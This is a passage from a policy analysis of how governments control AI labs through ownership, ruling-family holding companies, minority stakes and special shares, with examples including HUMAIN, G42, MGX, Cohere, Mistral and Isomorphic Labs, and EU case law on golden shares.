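The argument that ownership lets a state direct a lab rests on the residual right of control, which is the owner's right to decide whatever contracts leave open. This right covers a great deal in AI because a contract written in 2026 can't specify which models will be worth training in 2028. An owner can also dismiss the lab's head, who therefore has a reason to anticipate what the owner wants. When Martin asked Amin whether HUMAIN would raise its data-centre target, Amin replied, "If I get asked by His Royal Highness to accelerate, I will absolutely accelerate." He was talking about buildings, not research, but a chief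 executive of Mistral seems unlikely to say the same about a French minister.

There are fewer recorded orders than the theory suggests. The table lists the best-known state decisions beside the working labels for end states.

| Lab | Weights | Research direction | State decisions on the public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAIN | State direction over its own unpublished models; unsettled for joint ones | State direction over its own work | Creating the company, moving another state firm into it, selling 49 percent to Aramco |
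| TII | State direction until publication, then open release | State direction | Founding and funding the institute |
| Sberbank | State direction until publication, then open release | State direction | Telling the bank to cooperate with China on AI research |
| Apertus | Open release | Conditional support | Setting the universities' budgets and general goals |

Only the Russian order covers research. At the turn of 2025 the Kremlin published instructions in which President Vladimir Putin told the government and Sberbank to deepen cooperation with China in AI research and development. The order is good evidence that the state directs Sberbank, but weaker evidence that it can do so because it owns shares in the bank. Putin gave the order as president, in a list of instructions to the government, rather than through the finance ministry's votes at a shareholders' meeting, and he could probably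 have got much the same from a private bank.

The documented decisions about HUMAIN concern companies, money and buildings. PIF's aims as an owner are increasingly financial. In April 2026 its board approved a strategy that stresses returns, efficient investment and private participation (PIF 2026). Kurt Davis, an adviser at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that PIF has explicitly told its companies to draw less on the state. Such an instruction can affect research indirectly, because a lab that has to fund itself will rent out chips before using them for a speculative training run. HUMAIN has already agreed to set aside at least 50 megawatts of computing capacity for the models of the Canadian lab Cohere, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*.

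The list of known orders is short, so the labels in the table rest mainly on the state's legal rights, and much less on rights that anyone has seen it use. The owners may still be active, because most instructions to a state company never become public, and a manager chosen for agreeing with the owner needs few instructions.

### Managers who know more than ministers

Those legal rights may be worth less than they look, because ministers seldom understand the choices that a lab faces. Economists, following Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever's view in fact prevails. Suppose a minister understands a decision well enough to choose with probability *E*, and the lab's head does with probability *e*. An informed minister decides, and an uninformed one accepts the head's advice. The head then has real authority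 with probability

$$(1-E)\,e$$

If *E* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.8, the head decides 72 percent of the time, even though the minister always has the formal right to decide.

The state can raise *E* by hiring its own researchers, but the head then has less reason to study the options, because the minister is more likely to overrule the result. If *E* rises to 0.5 and the discouraged head lets *e* fall to 0.5, the chance that an informed person makes the decision falls from 0.1 + 0.72 = 0.82 to 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The state gains control, but the lab makes worse decisions. These numbers are invented, and the problem shrinks the more the minister and the head agree on what they want. It doesn't disappear, since the head of a lab usually wants a bigger lab.

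A state owner also has difficulty checking a lab's work afterwards. Amin told EnterpriseAM that ALLaM 34B, the version behind HUMAIN's chat app, was the most advanced Arabic-first model built in the Arab world, and that more than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators had helped refine it. A crown prince cannot independently verify such a claim unless someone outside the company tests the model. Open weights help because rival labs and universities can do the testing for free. Abu Dhabi also backs two institutes that publish models, so it can compare them. Sberbank's supervisory board can compare GigaChat with other published models, but a finance minister overseeing the bank will probably spend more time on its loans.

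### Published weights and foreign partners

The council cannot recall a Falcon model that TII has released, but this limits the state's control only if the state later changes its mind about that model. As owner, the state could have stopped the release, and it can withhold the next model. A state that wants its language widely used may even gain more by giving the weights away than by guarding them.

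Dependence on foreigners is a harder objection to answer, because it limits what an owner can order a lab to do. TII trained Falcon 180B on as many as 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. American sanctions make it difficult for Sberbank to buy such chips. While Amin was waiting for Washington to clear chip sales to Saudi Arabia, he guaranteed American officials that HUMAIN would not buy equipment from China's Huawei, as Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025) reported. A foreign government therefore influenced what HUMAIN could buy, although PIF owned the company. HUMAIN's later order from MiniMax spreads its dependence across the United States and China. Of the four projects, Apertus comes closest to domestic training, but the Swiss supercomputer also runs on Nvidia chips.

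In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that states without a leading lab can realistically control where a model runs, what data it sees and the rules for its use. They doubt that such states can train frontier models at the leaders' pace, because the cost grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. In three years at that rate, a budget that covers a leading training run today would cover between an eighth and a forty-third of one. HUMAIN seems to accept this limit. It builds the data centres itself but relies on partners for much of its model development, so the Saudi state has firm control over the machines and much less over what the best models on them can do.

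Yew and colleagues warn that companies selling "sovereign" AI may define sovereignty on their own terms, and they recommend measuring how much technology passes to the buyer. The Mistral agreement would then be judged by whether HUMAIN's engineers could train the next joint model without Mistral. Aramco's own transfer to Saudi control took decades. The company began under an American oil concession in 1933, the Saudi state completed its purchase in 1980, and the first Saudi president took office in 1984. The oil was still in the ground when Saudi managers took over, but a language model is out of date within a year or two, so HUMAIN has much less time to learn from its partners.

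## Holding companies controlled by a ruling family

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president, chairs G42, the best-known AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 is a technology group that runs data centres and trains models. It is not a ministry, and the state is not known to own most of it.

In this form of tie, a member of the ruling family controls a lab, or a company that invests in labs, through companies that may not formally belong to the state. A relative of the ruler doesn't create such a tie just by sitting on a lab's board, or by running a company for a state fund that could replace him.

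### Budget, disclosure, duties and succession

A public institute such as TII gets its budget from a government body, so an official must approve it and can cut it. A company controlled by a ruling family can pay for a training run from profits, loans or an investor's money without a finance ministry's approval. If the company sells mainly to the government, public money still reaches the lab, but as contract payments that would not appear in a research budget.

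Outsiders also learn less about a family company. G42 owns most of Presight, a listed data analysis firm, and announced when it sold part of its stake that it would keep about 68.5 percent. G42 itself is not listed, so no exchange requires it to disclose who its own shareholders are.

A law or decree normally defines a public institute's purpose, and state auditors can usually inspect the institute. A private company needs no public purpose, and its directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders.

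Succession could be the most important difference in the long run. A ruler can replace the chairman of a sovereign wealth fund by decree, and the fund keeps its shares. If a sheikh owns the shares himself, his post and his company can pass to different people. The president could appoint a new national security adviser while the old one, or his heirs, kept the lab. The state would then have to bargain with a company it had previously directed through one man.

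### The chain of ownership in Abu Dhabi

Besides his security post, Sheikh Tahnoon is deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and chairman of MGX, an AI investment company, according to Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans*. In January 2024 the president, who is also Abu Dhabi's ruler, made him head of a new council on AI and advanced technology, which announced the creation of MGX two months later. Sheikh Tahnoon takes part in running MGX and chaired its third board meeting of the year in October 2026, according to Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026).

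What he owns is much less clear than what positions he holds. He chairs Royal Group, a private holding company, and Altss, a website that profiles investors, describes Royal Group as controlling G42. That claim is plausible, but it is the most important connection between him and G42, and a commercial website is weak evidence for it.

The state owns part of G42 through Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund worth about $385 billion, which took a minority stake in 2020. In exchange, Mubadala gave G42 two companies, the IT services firm Injazat and Khazna Data Centers, according to Khan, in *UAE's Mubadala takes stake in Abu Dhabi AI firm Group 42*. The American private equity firm Silver Lake invested in 2021. Silver Lake then named five G42 directors, three of whom held senior posts in the government or a state fund: Sheikh Tahnoon, Khaldoon Al Mubarak (Mubadala's chief executive) and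 the chairman of Abu Dhabi's finance department. The other two were Silver Lake's co-chief executive and Peng Xiao, the head of G42.

G42 is the majority owner of Khazna, and MEED reported that MGX and Silver Lake have bought minority stakes in Khazna. G42 therefore has an interest in the company both directly and through MGX, which it founded with Mubadala.

| Link | What is known | What is not public |
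|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoon to Royal Group | He chairs it | How the family divides the shares |
| Royal Group to G42 | Altss describes it as controlling G42 | A share register that would confirm this, and the percentage |
| Mubadala, Silver Lake and Microsoft to G42 | Each has a minority stake | The sizes of the stakes and any special voting rights |
| G42 to its subsidiaries | About 68.5 percent of Presight and a majority of Khazna | The full ownership of several unlisted units |
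| G42 and Mubadala to MGX | Both are founding partners | How they divide the shares and votes |

A chain like this lets a family control more than it pays for. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the family owned 51 percent of G42. It could decide how G42 votes its Presight shares, and so control Presight, while its own share of Presight's profits was only

$$0.51 \times 0.685 \approx 0.35$$

### When a crown prince chairs a state company

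Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN falls outside this category, even though Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. Public bodies own its shares, so it is a state-owned lab. Day to day, working for the crown prince may still feel much like working for Sheikh Tahnoon.

MGX is harder to classify. If Mubadala has most of the votes, MGX is a state company with a royal chairman, like HUMAIN. If G42 has them, and Royal Group controls G42, then the family controls MGX. Press descriptions don't settle which is true. Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) calls MGX a sovereign wealth fund, while *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) calls it a state-backed investment firm. For now the chairman is the same either way, but the difference would start to matter if he left, or if G42 and Mubadala disagreed about what MGX should buy.

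### Models from G42 and MBZUAI

G42's model-building company, Inception, works closely with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a graduate university that Abu Dhabi founded in 2019. MBZUAI is a public institution, so on its own it would belong under state ownership, like TII. But it has built several models with G42 companies, and some of the same people have overseen both. Khaldoon Al Mubarak has chaired the university's board of trustees, and Peng Xiao has served on the board.

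Their best-known joint work is Jais, a family of Arabic and English language models. Inception, MBZUAI and the American chip company Cerebras trained the first version in 2023, using a supercomputer in California that Cerebras had built with G42. Most of the group's known language models have open weights:

| Model | Makers | Starting point | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 13B (2023) | Inception, MBZUAI, Cerebras | From scratch | Open |
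| Jais 70B (2024) | Inception | Meta's Llama 2 | Open |
| Med42 v2 (2024), for medicine | M42, a health company that G42 and Mubadala formed | Meta's Llama 3 | Open, under Meta's licence terms |
| K2 Think (2025) | MBZUAI, with G42 | Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 | Open |
| Jais 2 (2025) | Inception, MBZUAI, Cerebras | From scratch | Open |
| K2-V2 (2025) | MBZUAI | From scratch | Open, with training data and code |

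MBZUAI also set up IFM, the institute that published six models with their data and code in September 2026. G42 publicly supports this approach. In July 2026 it joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker Nvidia started, and Peng Xiao called open models at the frontier "essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*).

G42 companies also sell finished systems to governments and the oil industry, generally without publishing the weights. The group is very private, but its published models allow some outside scrutiny. Researchers can download Jais and test how it answers questions about Emirati politics, though they can't learn from the files who chose the project or whether a customer has a different version.

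### MGX's stakes in American labs

MGX has invested in three competing American labs. In 2026 it joined a $20 billion funding round at xAI, co-led a $30 billion round at Anthropic and a $122 billion round at OpenAI, and took part in a further $65 billion round at Anthropic. It bought more Anthropic shares when the company went public in November. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that its Anthropic stake had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion by the close of trading on 19 November.

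The gain brings very little control. Anthropic has five classes of common stock and sells only one of them to the public, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explained. A trust elects most of the directors. On nearly everything else, one share belonging to a company of seven founders carries 50.1 percent of the votes, an arrangement that Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, also described. All other shareholders together have

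$$1 - 0.501 = 0.499 < 0.5$$

so MGX could buy every other share in Anthropic and still lose the vote. That makes its position weaker than the Tern state's 10 percent, which at least became decisive when two equal founders fell out.

MGX's rights at the other two labs are less clear, but both labs seem hard for an outside shareholder to steer. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave a non-profit foundation the right to appoint the company's board. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls.

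An investor without votes can still have influence if a lab expects to need its money again. MGX has invested in several rounds at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a chief executive planning the next round has a reason to keep it happy. That reason is weaker once a lab is listed on a stock exchange, because it can then raise money from many other investors.

MGX also has obligations to outside investors. Its first fund closed with $49 billion in commitments, and *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) notes that Abu Dhabi had not previously relied on outside investors for such a fund. These investors want returns and would presumably object if MGX pushed one of its labs into an unprofitable project to please the UAE government.

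MGX may end up with more influence over Mistral than over Anthropic, because it would help supply Mistral's computing power. MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, plan up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France, and Varghese reported that Mistral will have priority access. If Mistral trains its models there, it would find it harder than Anthropic does to ignore MGX.

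### Microsoft's conditions

Foreigners also set conditions for G42. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024 and took a board seat, after G42 removed equipment made by China's Huawei and moved work onto Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also obtained rights to audit how G42 used its technology, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. The deal is based on commitments known as the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* presents as the first of its kind. Public descriptions of the agreement give much more detail about its purpose than about what would happen if G42 broke it.

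Microsoft's single board seat cannot outvote the controlling family, so its leverage comes from the audits and from the possibility that it would withdraw its cloud services and technology. But Microsoft isn't a wholly independent inspector because, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, it launched a data-centre fund with MGX and two American investment firms. The fund could reach $100 billion.

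The agreement is also some of the best evidence that the state can direct G42. A government that gives another government assurances about a company's conduct must expect the company to comply. The National (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that the UAE government had worked to address American concerns about transactions involving China. This implies that the United States complained to the government and expected companies to change course.

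### Chip licences

G42 needs American chips for its largest projects, and the US government decides whether it can buy them. Before the first large approvals, Sheikh Tahnoon and G42 executives travelled to Washington repeatedly to lobby for access to the chips, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. Tahnoon lobbied both as the UAE's national security adviser and as G42's chairman.

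In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and HUMAIN each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). That is nearly nine times as many chips as HUMAIN used for ALLaM, although the chips differ, and 7 percent of the 500,000 a year that the wider US–UAE partnership could allow.

G42 runs its American chips inside a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of controls on who can use them and how, which it described in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. By early 2026 it had also agreed to build a "common operating picture", a monitoring system that would let American officials check for misuse of its clusters. In April the State Department tied continued chip access to "demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After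 Joint Meeting* (2026).

The terms changed again on 10 July 2026, when a new American rule took effect. The Commerce Department gave its reasons in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), among them the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that year. The rule sorts buyers in a way that bears directly on the difference between a ministry and a family company:

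- UAE government agencies can receive advanced chips without a licence, with no end date.
- State-owned corporations don't share in that approval and have to apply separately.
- G42 and its cloud company Core42 can receive the chips without a licence until 6 April 2027.
- MGX still needs licences, but the department intends to review its applications favourably.

The rule covers only the UAE, so HUMAIN gained nothing from it. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that even an approved company remains subject to other American restrictions on who uses the chips and for what.

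G42's permission expires automatically in April unless the department announces otherwise. To keep it without applying again, G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" by then, a phrase the rule doesn't define. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to form a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment.

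The United States can therefore block G42's chip purchases but cannot choose its research. The chips G42 already owns would keep working after the expiry, but the company would gradually fall behind as the computing power needed for a leading model grew and its own supply did not. Each renewal also gives the United States a chance to ask for more, and so far it has obtained the removal of Huawei equipment, a monitoring system and talks about ownership.

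### Speed, accountability and the American veto

Critics of this form could argue that it gives a state the fastest and least accountable control over a lab. Sheikh Tahnoon can make a decision as national security adviser and carry it out as chairman, without going through a finance ministry or parliament. The UAE's dealings with Washington suggest that this arrangement is fast. Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war with Iran began, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Next Web, and G42 had its licence-free access by July.

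That evidence concerns diplomacy and purchasing, and the public record contains no comparable order for Inception to train or abandon a model. No one has shown that this form is faster than the others. TII's council can also redirect its institute without consulting shareholders, and Putin needed only a published list of instructions to direct Sberbank to work with China.

The charge of weak accountability is better supported, because outsiders can't establish who owns G42. How much less accountable a family company is than a state-owned one depends on the country. Moving a lab from a ministry to a family company removes fewer checks in Abu Dhabi than it would in Norway, because Abu Dhabi has no elected parliament that could question a ministry's budget.

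Sheikh Tahnoon's private business makes the problem more serious. MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a firm affiliated with President Trump's family. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon also bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial shortly before Trump returned to office. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the July rule. Helberg rejected the suggestion that the UAE had obtained technology it couldn't otherwise have had, and nobody has made a finding of improper conduct. Democratic minority staff on the Senate Banking Committee wrote that it was unclear what further transactions had taken place, which is hard to determine for a network of private companies.

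These deals also weaken the argument that Washington's veto restrains the family. The veto works only if American officials are willing to use it, and they have commercial and military reasons to keep selling. It also protects American interests, so a US official who can find out whether a Chinese customer is using a G42 cluster still has little reason to care whether Inception spends next year on Arabic medicine or on surveillance software. The veto limits the size of G42's projects and its choice of partners, but leaves most other decisions to its chairman.

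If the family does control G42, the company's unpublished weights and research direction are both under state direction, within the American limit on chips. Jais and the other published models are in open release. If Sheikh Tahnoon lost his government posts but kept the company, G42 would move from state direction to company control. If G42 sells a majority stake to American companies before April 2027, its research and any new weights will come under foreign control.

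## Minority public shareholdings and special shares

A government that wants some say in a privately founded lab often buys a few percent of its shares. Canada agreed to do this in October 2026 with Cohere, a Toronto lab that makes models for businesses and governments. A month later, Germany confirmed that it planned to buy a stake in the company for one euro.

In this form of tie, a public body holds either too few shares to win a vote alone or a special share, which has almost no financial value but lets its holder veto certain decisions. If several public bodies hold a majority between them and vote together, the lab is state-owned in practice, as the mining company Vale was. The category excludes grants with strict conditions. It also excludes laws that let a minister block foreign takeovers, because the minister can use them on companies in which the state owns no shares.

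### What a shareholder can get

Buying shares can bring a government several kinds of right, and it may get some without the others:

- **Financial rights** entitle it to a part of any dividends and of the price if someone buys the company.
- **Votes** let it take part in electing directors and approving major changes, usually in proportion to its shares.
- **A board seat** gives it information and a voice in large decisions. But directors generally owe their duties to the company, so a ministry's nominee isn't free to vote simply as the minister wishes.
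- **Consent rights** mean that the company cannot take certain steps, such as selling a division, unless the government agrees.
- **Contract conditions** are promises that the company makes in return for the money, for example to keep a research centre open.

A shareholder with 4 percent gets little power from its votes, so any real influence has to come from consent rights or contract conditions. If a government with a consent right refuses, the company has no authority to act. If the government has only a contract, the company can break its promise, and the government can then sue for money or stop paying. Those remedies may be enough for a promise about jobs, but they are much less useful for one about model weights, because damages can't undo the copying of a model.

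### Canada's stake in Cohere

On 29 October 2026 Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, committed the government to buying up to C$1.6 billion of shares in Cohere. *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists what the company promised in return. Cohere will remain incorporated and headquartered in Canada. By 2030 it will create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure there. It will also invest in Canadian research partnerships and keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government research body. The government will pay in stages, and Cohere will report regularly on its progress.

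Cohere has to commit more to Canadian infrastructure than it will receive from the government. The jobs promise is also large for a company that expects to have only a little over 1,000 employees once it completes its merger with the German lab Aleph Alpha. The infrastructure promise may be easier to keep. Cohere plans to spend C$4 billion on research and infrastructure by the end of 2031, according to Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*.

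None of the published conditions covers model weights, so they allow Cohere to publish a model, license it abroad or withdraw it without asking the Canadian government. The research conditions cover where Cohere does some of its research and with whom, but not which models it trains. Cohere has publicly promised only to continue working with the safety institute, which could gain real influence if Cohere needed its approval before a release. The government did not announce a board seat or a veto.

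As published, the promise to keep Cohere's incorporation and headquarters in Canada does not protect against a foreign takeover. An American company could buy every share and leave both in Canada. Google did roughly this with DeepMind, which stayed in London after its sale in 2014 while final decisions moved to California. The full agreement may contain a change-of-control clause. If it doesn't, Canada would have to rely on its foreign investment law, which it could use without owning any shares.

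Paying in stages gives the government most of its leverage early. If it pays in four equal parts, it can still withhold the last C$400 million from a company that has moved its researchers abroad. After that payment, it has only its shares and any penalties in the contract. The jobs and infrastructure promises run to 2030, so a government that pays everything by 2028 would lose its best means of enforcing them with two years left to run.

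How large is the stake? Trinh gives Cohere's value as C$36 billion. The answer depends on whether this figure already includes the roughly C$7 billion of new money that the company is raising:

$$\frac{1.6}{36} \approx 4.4\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1.6}{36+7} \approx 3.7\%$$

The higher percentage is probably right. Before the announcement, the talks were about a deal valuing Cohere at US$20 billion (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*). At C$1.40 to the US dollar, that is C$28 billion, and adding C$7 billion gives C$35 billion, very close to the reported value. The match isn't proof, since the price may have risen during the talks. Canada will reach 4.4 percent only if it pays the full amount.

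Canada's stake in Cohere is too small to decide much by voting. The company has more than 60 investors, and Canada's votes would matter only if the larger ones split almost evenly. Canada cannot replace Aidan Gomez, the chief executive, or rewrite the research plan.

### Germany's one-euro stake

Germany's finance ministry has approved buying a stake in Cohere for a symbolic euro, Knauth (2026) reported in *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation* on 26 November 2026. The news magazine *Der Spiegel* had revealed the plan, and the digital ministry confirmed it. The purchase is to give Germany what *1-Euro-Beteiligung* (2026) calls far-reaching special rights.

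The ministry has described these rights only in general terms. Its spokesman said that there were concrete "governance guarantees" to protect digital sovereignty, and that Cohere had committed to strengthening Germany's competitiveness in AI and to securing jobs, research and investment there. Those commitments closely resemble the ones Cohere made to Canada. The governance guarantees are new, and they could range from a veto over a takeover to a right to advance notice of one.

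Germany probably owes its rights more to the merger agreement than to the euro it paid for the share. When Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed that agreement in September, Cohere (2026) promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". Aleph Alpha was one of the few German companies that trained language models, and the merger in effect hands it to a Canadian one. Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, described a combined company with headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin. Cohere still needed regulators to approve the merger, and it wanted German ministries and companies as customers. Germany could therefore offer Cohere things worth far more than the price of the share.

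Canada is paying over a billion dollars for a stake with no announced veto, while Germany may get a veto for almost nothing. A government's influence over a lab can therefore depend more on what the lab needs from the government than on how much stock the government buys. Germany may still want a larger stake as well as a veto, since Knauth reported that the government was examining one. A larger stake would bring votes and a share of the profits, but it would add little to Germany's power to block decisions if Germany already had a veto.

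Germany isn't the first to pay this price. Sberbank bought a special share in the Russian internet company Yandex for one euro in 2009.

### How a special share works

British governments made special shares common in the 1980s, when they were selling state companies and wanted to keep some of them out of foreign hands. The mechanism is simple:

1. The company changes its articles, the rules under which it operates, to create a separate class of shares containing a single share.
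2. The articles list the decisions that need the written consent of whoever holds that share.
3. The articles count any change to the list as a change to the rights of that class, which also needs the holder's consent. The other shareholders therefore can't vote the veto away.
4. Only a minister or another public body may hold the share, so the government cannot lose it to a private buyer by accident.

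The British government still holds a £1 special share in Rolls-Royce, the engine maker. The share requires the company to get the government's consent before selling its nuclear business, which makes the reactors for British submarines. It gives the government no meaningful part of the profits and no power to tell Rolls-Royce which engines to design.

A government keeps a veto of this kind however many ordinary shares the lab issues. If the lab doubles the number by issuing new shares to other investors, a 4 percent stake falls to 2 percent, but the special share still lets the government refuse the same decisions.

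How useful a special share is to a government depends on which decisions it covers, and a list written for an engine maker would suit a lab badly. Rolls-Royce would lose its reactor business by selling it, but a lab that licenses its weights to a foreign company still has them, so a lawyer could plausibly argue that it has disposed of nothing. A useful special share in a lab would have to explicitly name the licensing of weights, along with the sale of the company and the closure of its main research centre. It would also have to cover publication if the government wanted a say in that.

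### What the EU Court of Justice allows

Germany and France have less freedom to write such a list than Britain or Canada, because the EU treaties forbid restrictions on the movement of capital among member states and with the rest of the world. The EU Court of Justice treats most special shares as restrictions, because investors are less willing to buy into a company if a minister can block their plans. A government can still defend a special share on grounds such as public security, but it must show that the share suits that purpose and goes no further than necessary.

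Two judgments of 4 June 2002 show how the Court separates lawful special shares from unlawful ones. One concerned France's special share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. Investors needed a minister's approval before their holdings could pass certain thresholds, the lowest of which was a tenth of the capital. France said that the share protected its oil supply in a crisis. The Court accepted that aim but ruled against the share because investors had no way to know in advance when the minister would refuse.

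Belgium won its case on the same day. Its special shares in two gas companies let the minister oppose the sale of strategic assets such as pipelines. The companies didn't need prior approval. The minister could object only within a strict time limit, on grounds of energy policy and with written reasons, and the companies could challenge the objection in court.

Britain had a £1 special share in the airport operator BAA, whose articles also stopped anyone from holding more than 15 percent of the votes. Britain argued that this was ordinary company law, which any shareholders might agree on, but the Court rejected the argument in 2003. In 2007 it ruled against a German law on Volkswagen that capped each shareholder's votes at 20 percent, let a fifth of the votes block major decisions, and reserved supervisory board seats for the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony. Germany dropped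 the cap and the seats but kept the low blocking threshold, and the Court dismissed a further case against it in 2013.

A special share in a lab would be legally safest if it copied the Belgian one. For example, the minister might have 30 days to oppose a transfer of model weights used in hospital or military systems, and would have to give reasons that a judge could review. A general right to refuse any merger would resemble the French share that failed in court.

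The Court also doesn't accept purely economic aims as a justification for a veto, and much of what the digital ministry has said about Cohere concerns competitiveness, jobs and investment. Cohere can promise those things in a contract. To defend a veto in court, Germany would have to explain digital sovereignty as a matter of security. The American order to Anthropic in June 2026 would help, because a ministry that depended on a model could cite it as a case of a foreign government interrupting access.

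These judgments may not apply fully to Cohere. In most of them, a state had obtained special rights through legislation or while privatising a company. Cohere was never a state company, and it seems to have granted Germany's rights by agreement. Germany could argue that it negotiated for protection as any investor might. But a private investor who put in one euro would never get such terms, and Germany presumably got them because it is a government. The Court has not decided a case about a special share in an AI lab.

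### Mistral's shareholders

Bpifrance, a French public investment bank, has held shares in Mistral since the lab's first funding round in 2023. The French state and the Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial institution, jointly own the bank. Bpifrance has invested alongside much larger private shareholders and has no publicly known veto over Mistral's decisions. EU state aid rules encourage this kind of arrangement because they generally don't treat public money as aid if the public investor accepts the same terms as private investors.

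Mistral's larger investors have mostly been foreign. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, led the 2025 round, investing €1.3 billion for about 11 percent of the lab and a seat on its strategic committee. That round valued Mistral at $14 billion, according to Fortune (2026). In September 2026 Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion. Kobie (2026), in *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*, named South Korea's Samsung Electronics and the Scaleup Europe Fund as the round's leaders. Boero (2026), in *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?*, counted American, Asian and Gulf investors among the backers and asked how far the "French champion" still controls its own capital.

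Investors' nationality alone doesn't determine who controls a lab. Founders can stay in charge if foreign investors each hold a few percent and disagree with one another, but not if a single foreign investor holds a majority. Mistral remains a French company headquartered in Paris, and no foreign shareholder is known to control it.

The Scaleup Europe Fund makes the public share of Mistral harder to count because it mixes public and private money. The European Commission set up the fund with private investors, and a private manager chooses the investments. Mistral therefore has public investment from both France and the EU. Neither investment comes with a known right to decide on a release or a research project, and the fund's manager must also consider the private investors' returns.

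France's foreign investment law gives it more power to prevent a foreign takeover of Mistral than Bpifrance's shares do. A buyer from outside Europe needs the economy minister's approval to acquire more than a quarter of the votes in many companies that work on sensitive technologies, including AI. In 2020 France used these powers to stop the American company Teledyne from buying Photonis, which makes night-vision components for the military. The minister could probably block a similar offer for Mistral even if Bpifrance had never invested.

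### British money in an Alphabet company

Britain's Sovereign AI fund, which has up to £500 million, buys shares in AI companies and gives some of them computing time. It has invested in Isomorphic Labs, a London-based company that trains models to help design drugs. Isomorphic is hard to classify. It fits this form because a public body holds a minority of its shares, but Alphabet, Google's American parent company, founded it in 2021 and still controls it.

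Alphabet can choose the head of Isomorphic, change its research plan and decide who receives the weights of its models. Isomorphic and Google DeepMind jointly developed AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. In November 2024 Google DeepMind made the model's weights available to academics who apply for them, for non-commercial use only. Britain had no part in that decision, and a minority holding would not give it a say in the release of the next model.

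Britain will share in the profits if Isomorphic's drugs succeed, and shareholders often learn more about a company than outsiders do. But Britain has little bargaining power, because Alphabet could pay for all of Isomorphic's work itself if Britain stopped investing. Canada, by contrast, can withhold money that Cohere needs. The US government, as Alphabet's home government, could also give the company orders.

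The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives British ministers more control than the shares do. It covers purchases of technology as well as of companies, and in 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They might be able to stop Isomorphic from licensing its weights to a buyer they distrusted. They would find it much harder to keep the weights from Alphabet, which may already have copies in its data centres.

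Counting only what the shareholdings contribute, the end states for the three labs' unpublished models are as follows.

| Lab | Public shareholder | Weights | Research direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Canada, and Germany if it completes its purchase | Company control; state veto if Germany's rights cover a sale or transfer | Conditional support |
| Mistral | Bpifrance, and the EU through a fund | Company control | Company control |
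| Isomorphic Labs | Britain's Sovereign AI fund | Foreign control | Foreign control |

### Whether a small stake keeps a lab at home

Governments mostly defend these investments as a way to keep a lab in the country. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said when announcing the Cohere stake that founders should not have to leave Canada to succeed worldwide. The argument is roughly that a growing lab soon needs more money than private investors at home will provide, so it turns to foreign investors, and eventually a foreign company buys it. Public money closes part of the gap and comes with a promise from the lab to stay. It may also reassure customers, since a ministry that fears losing access to American models has a reason to prefer a lab its own government backs.

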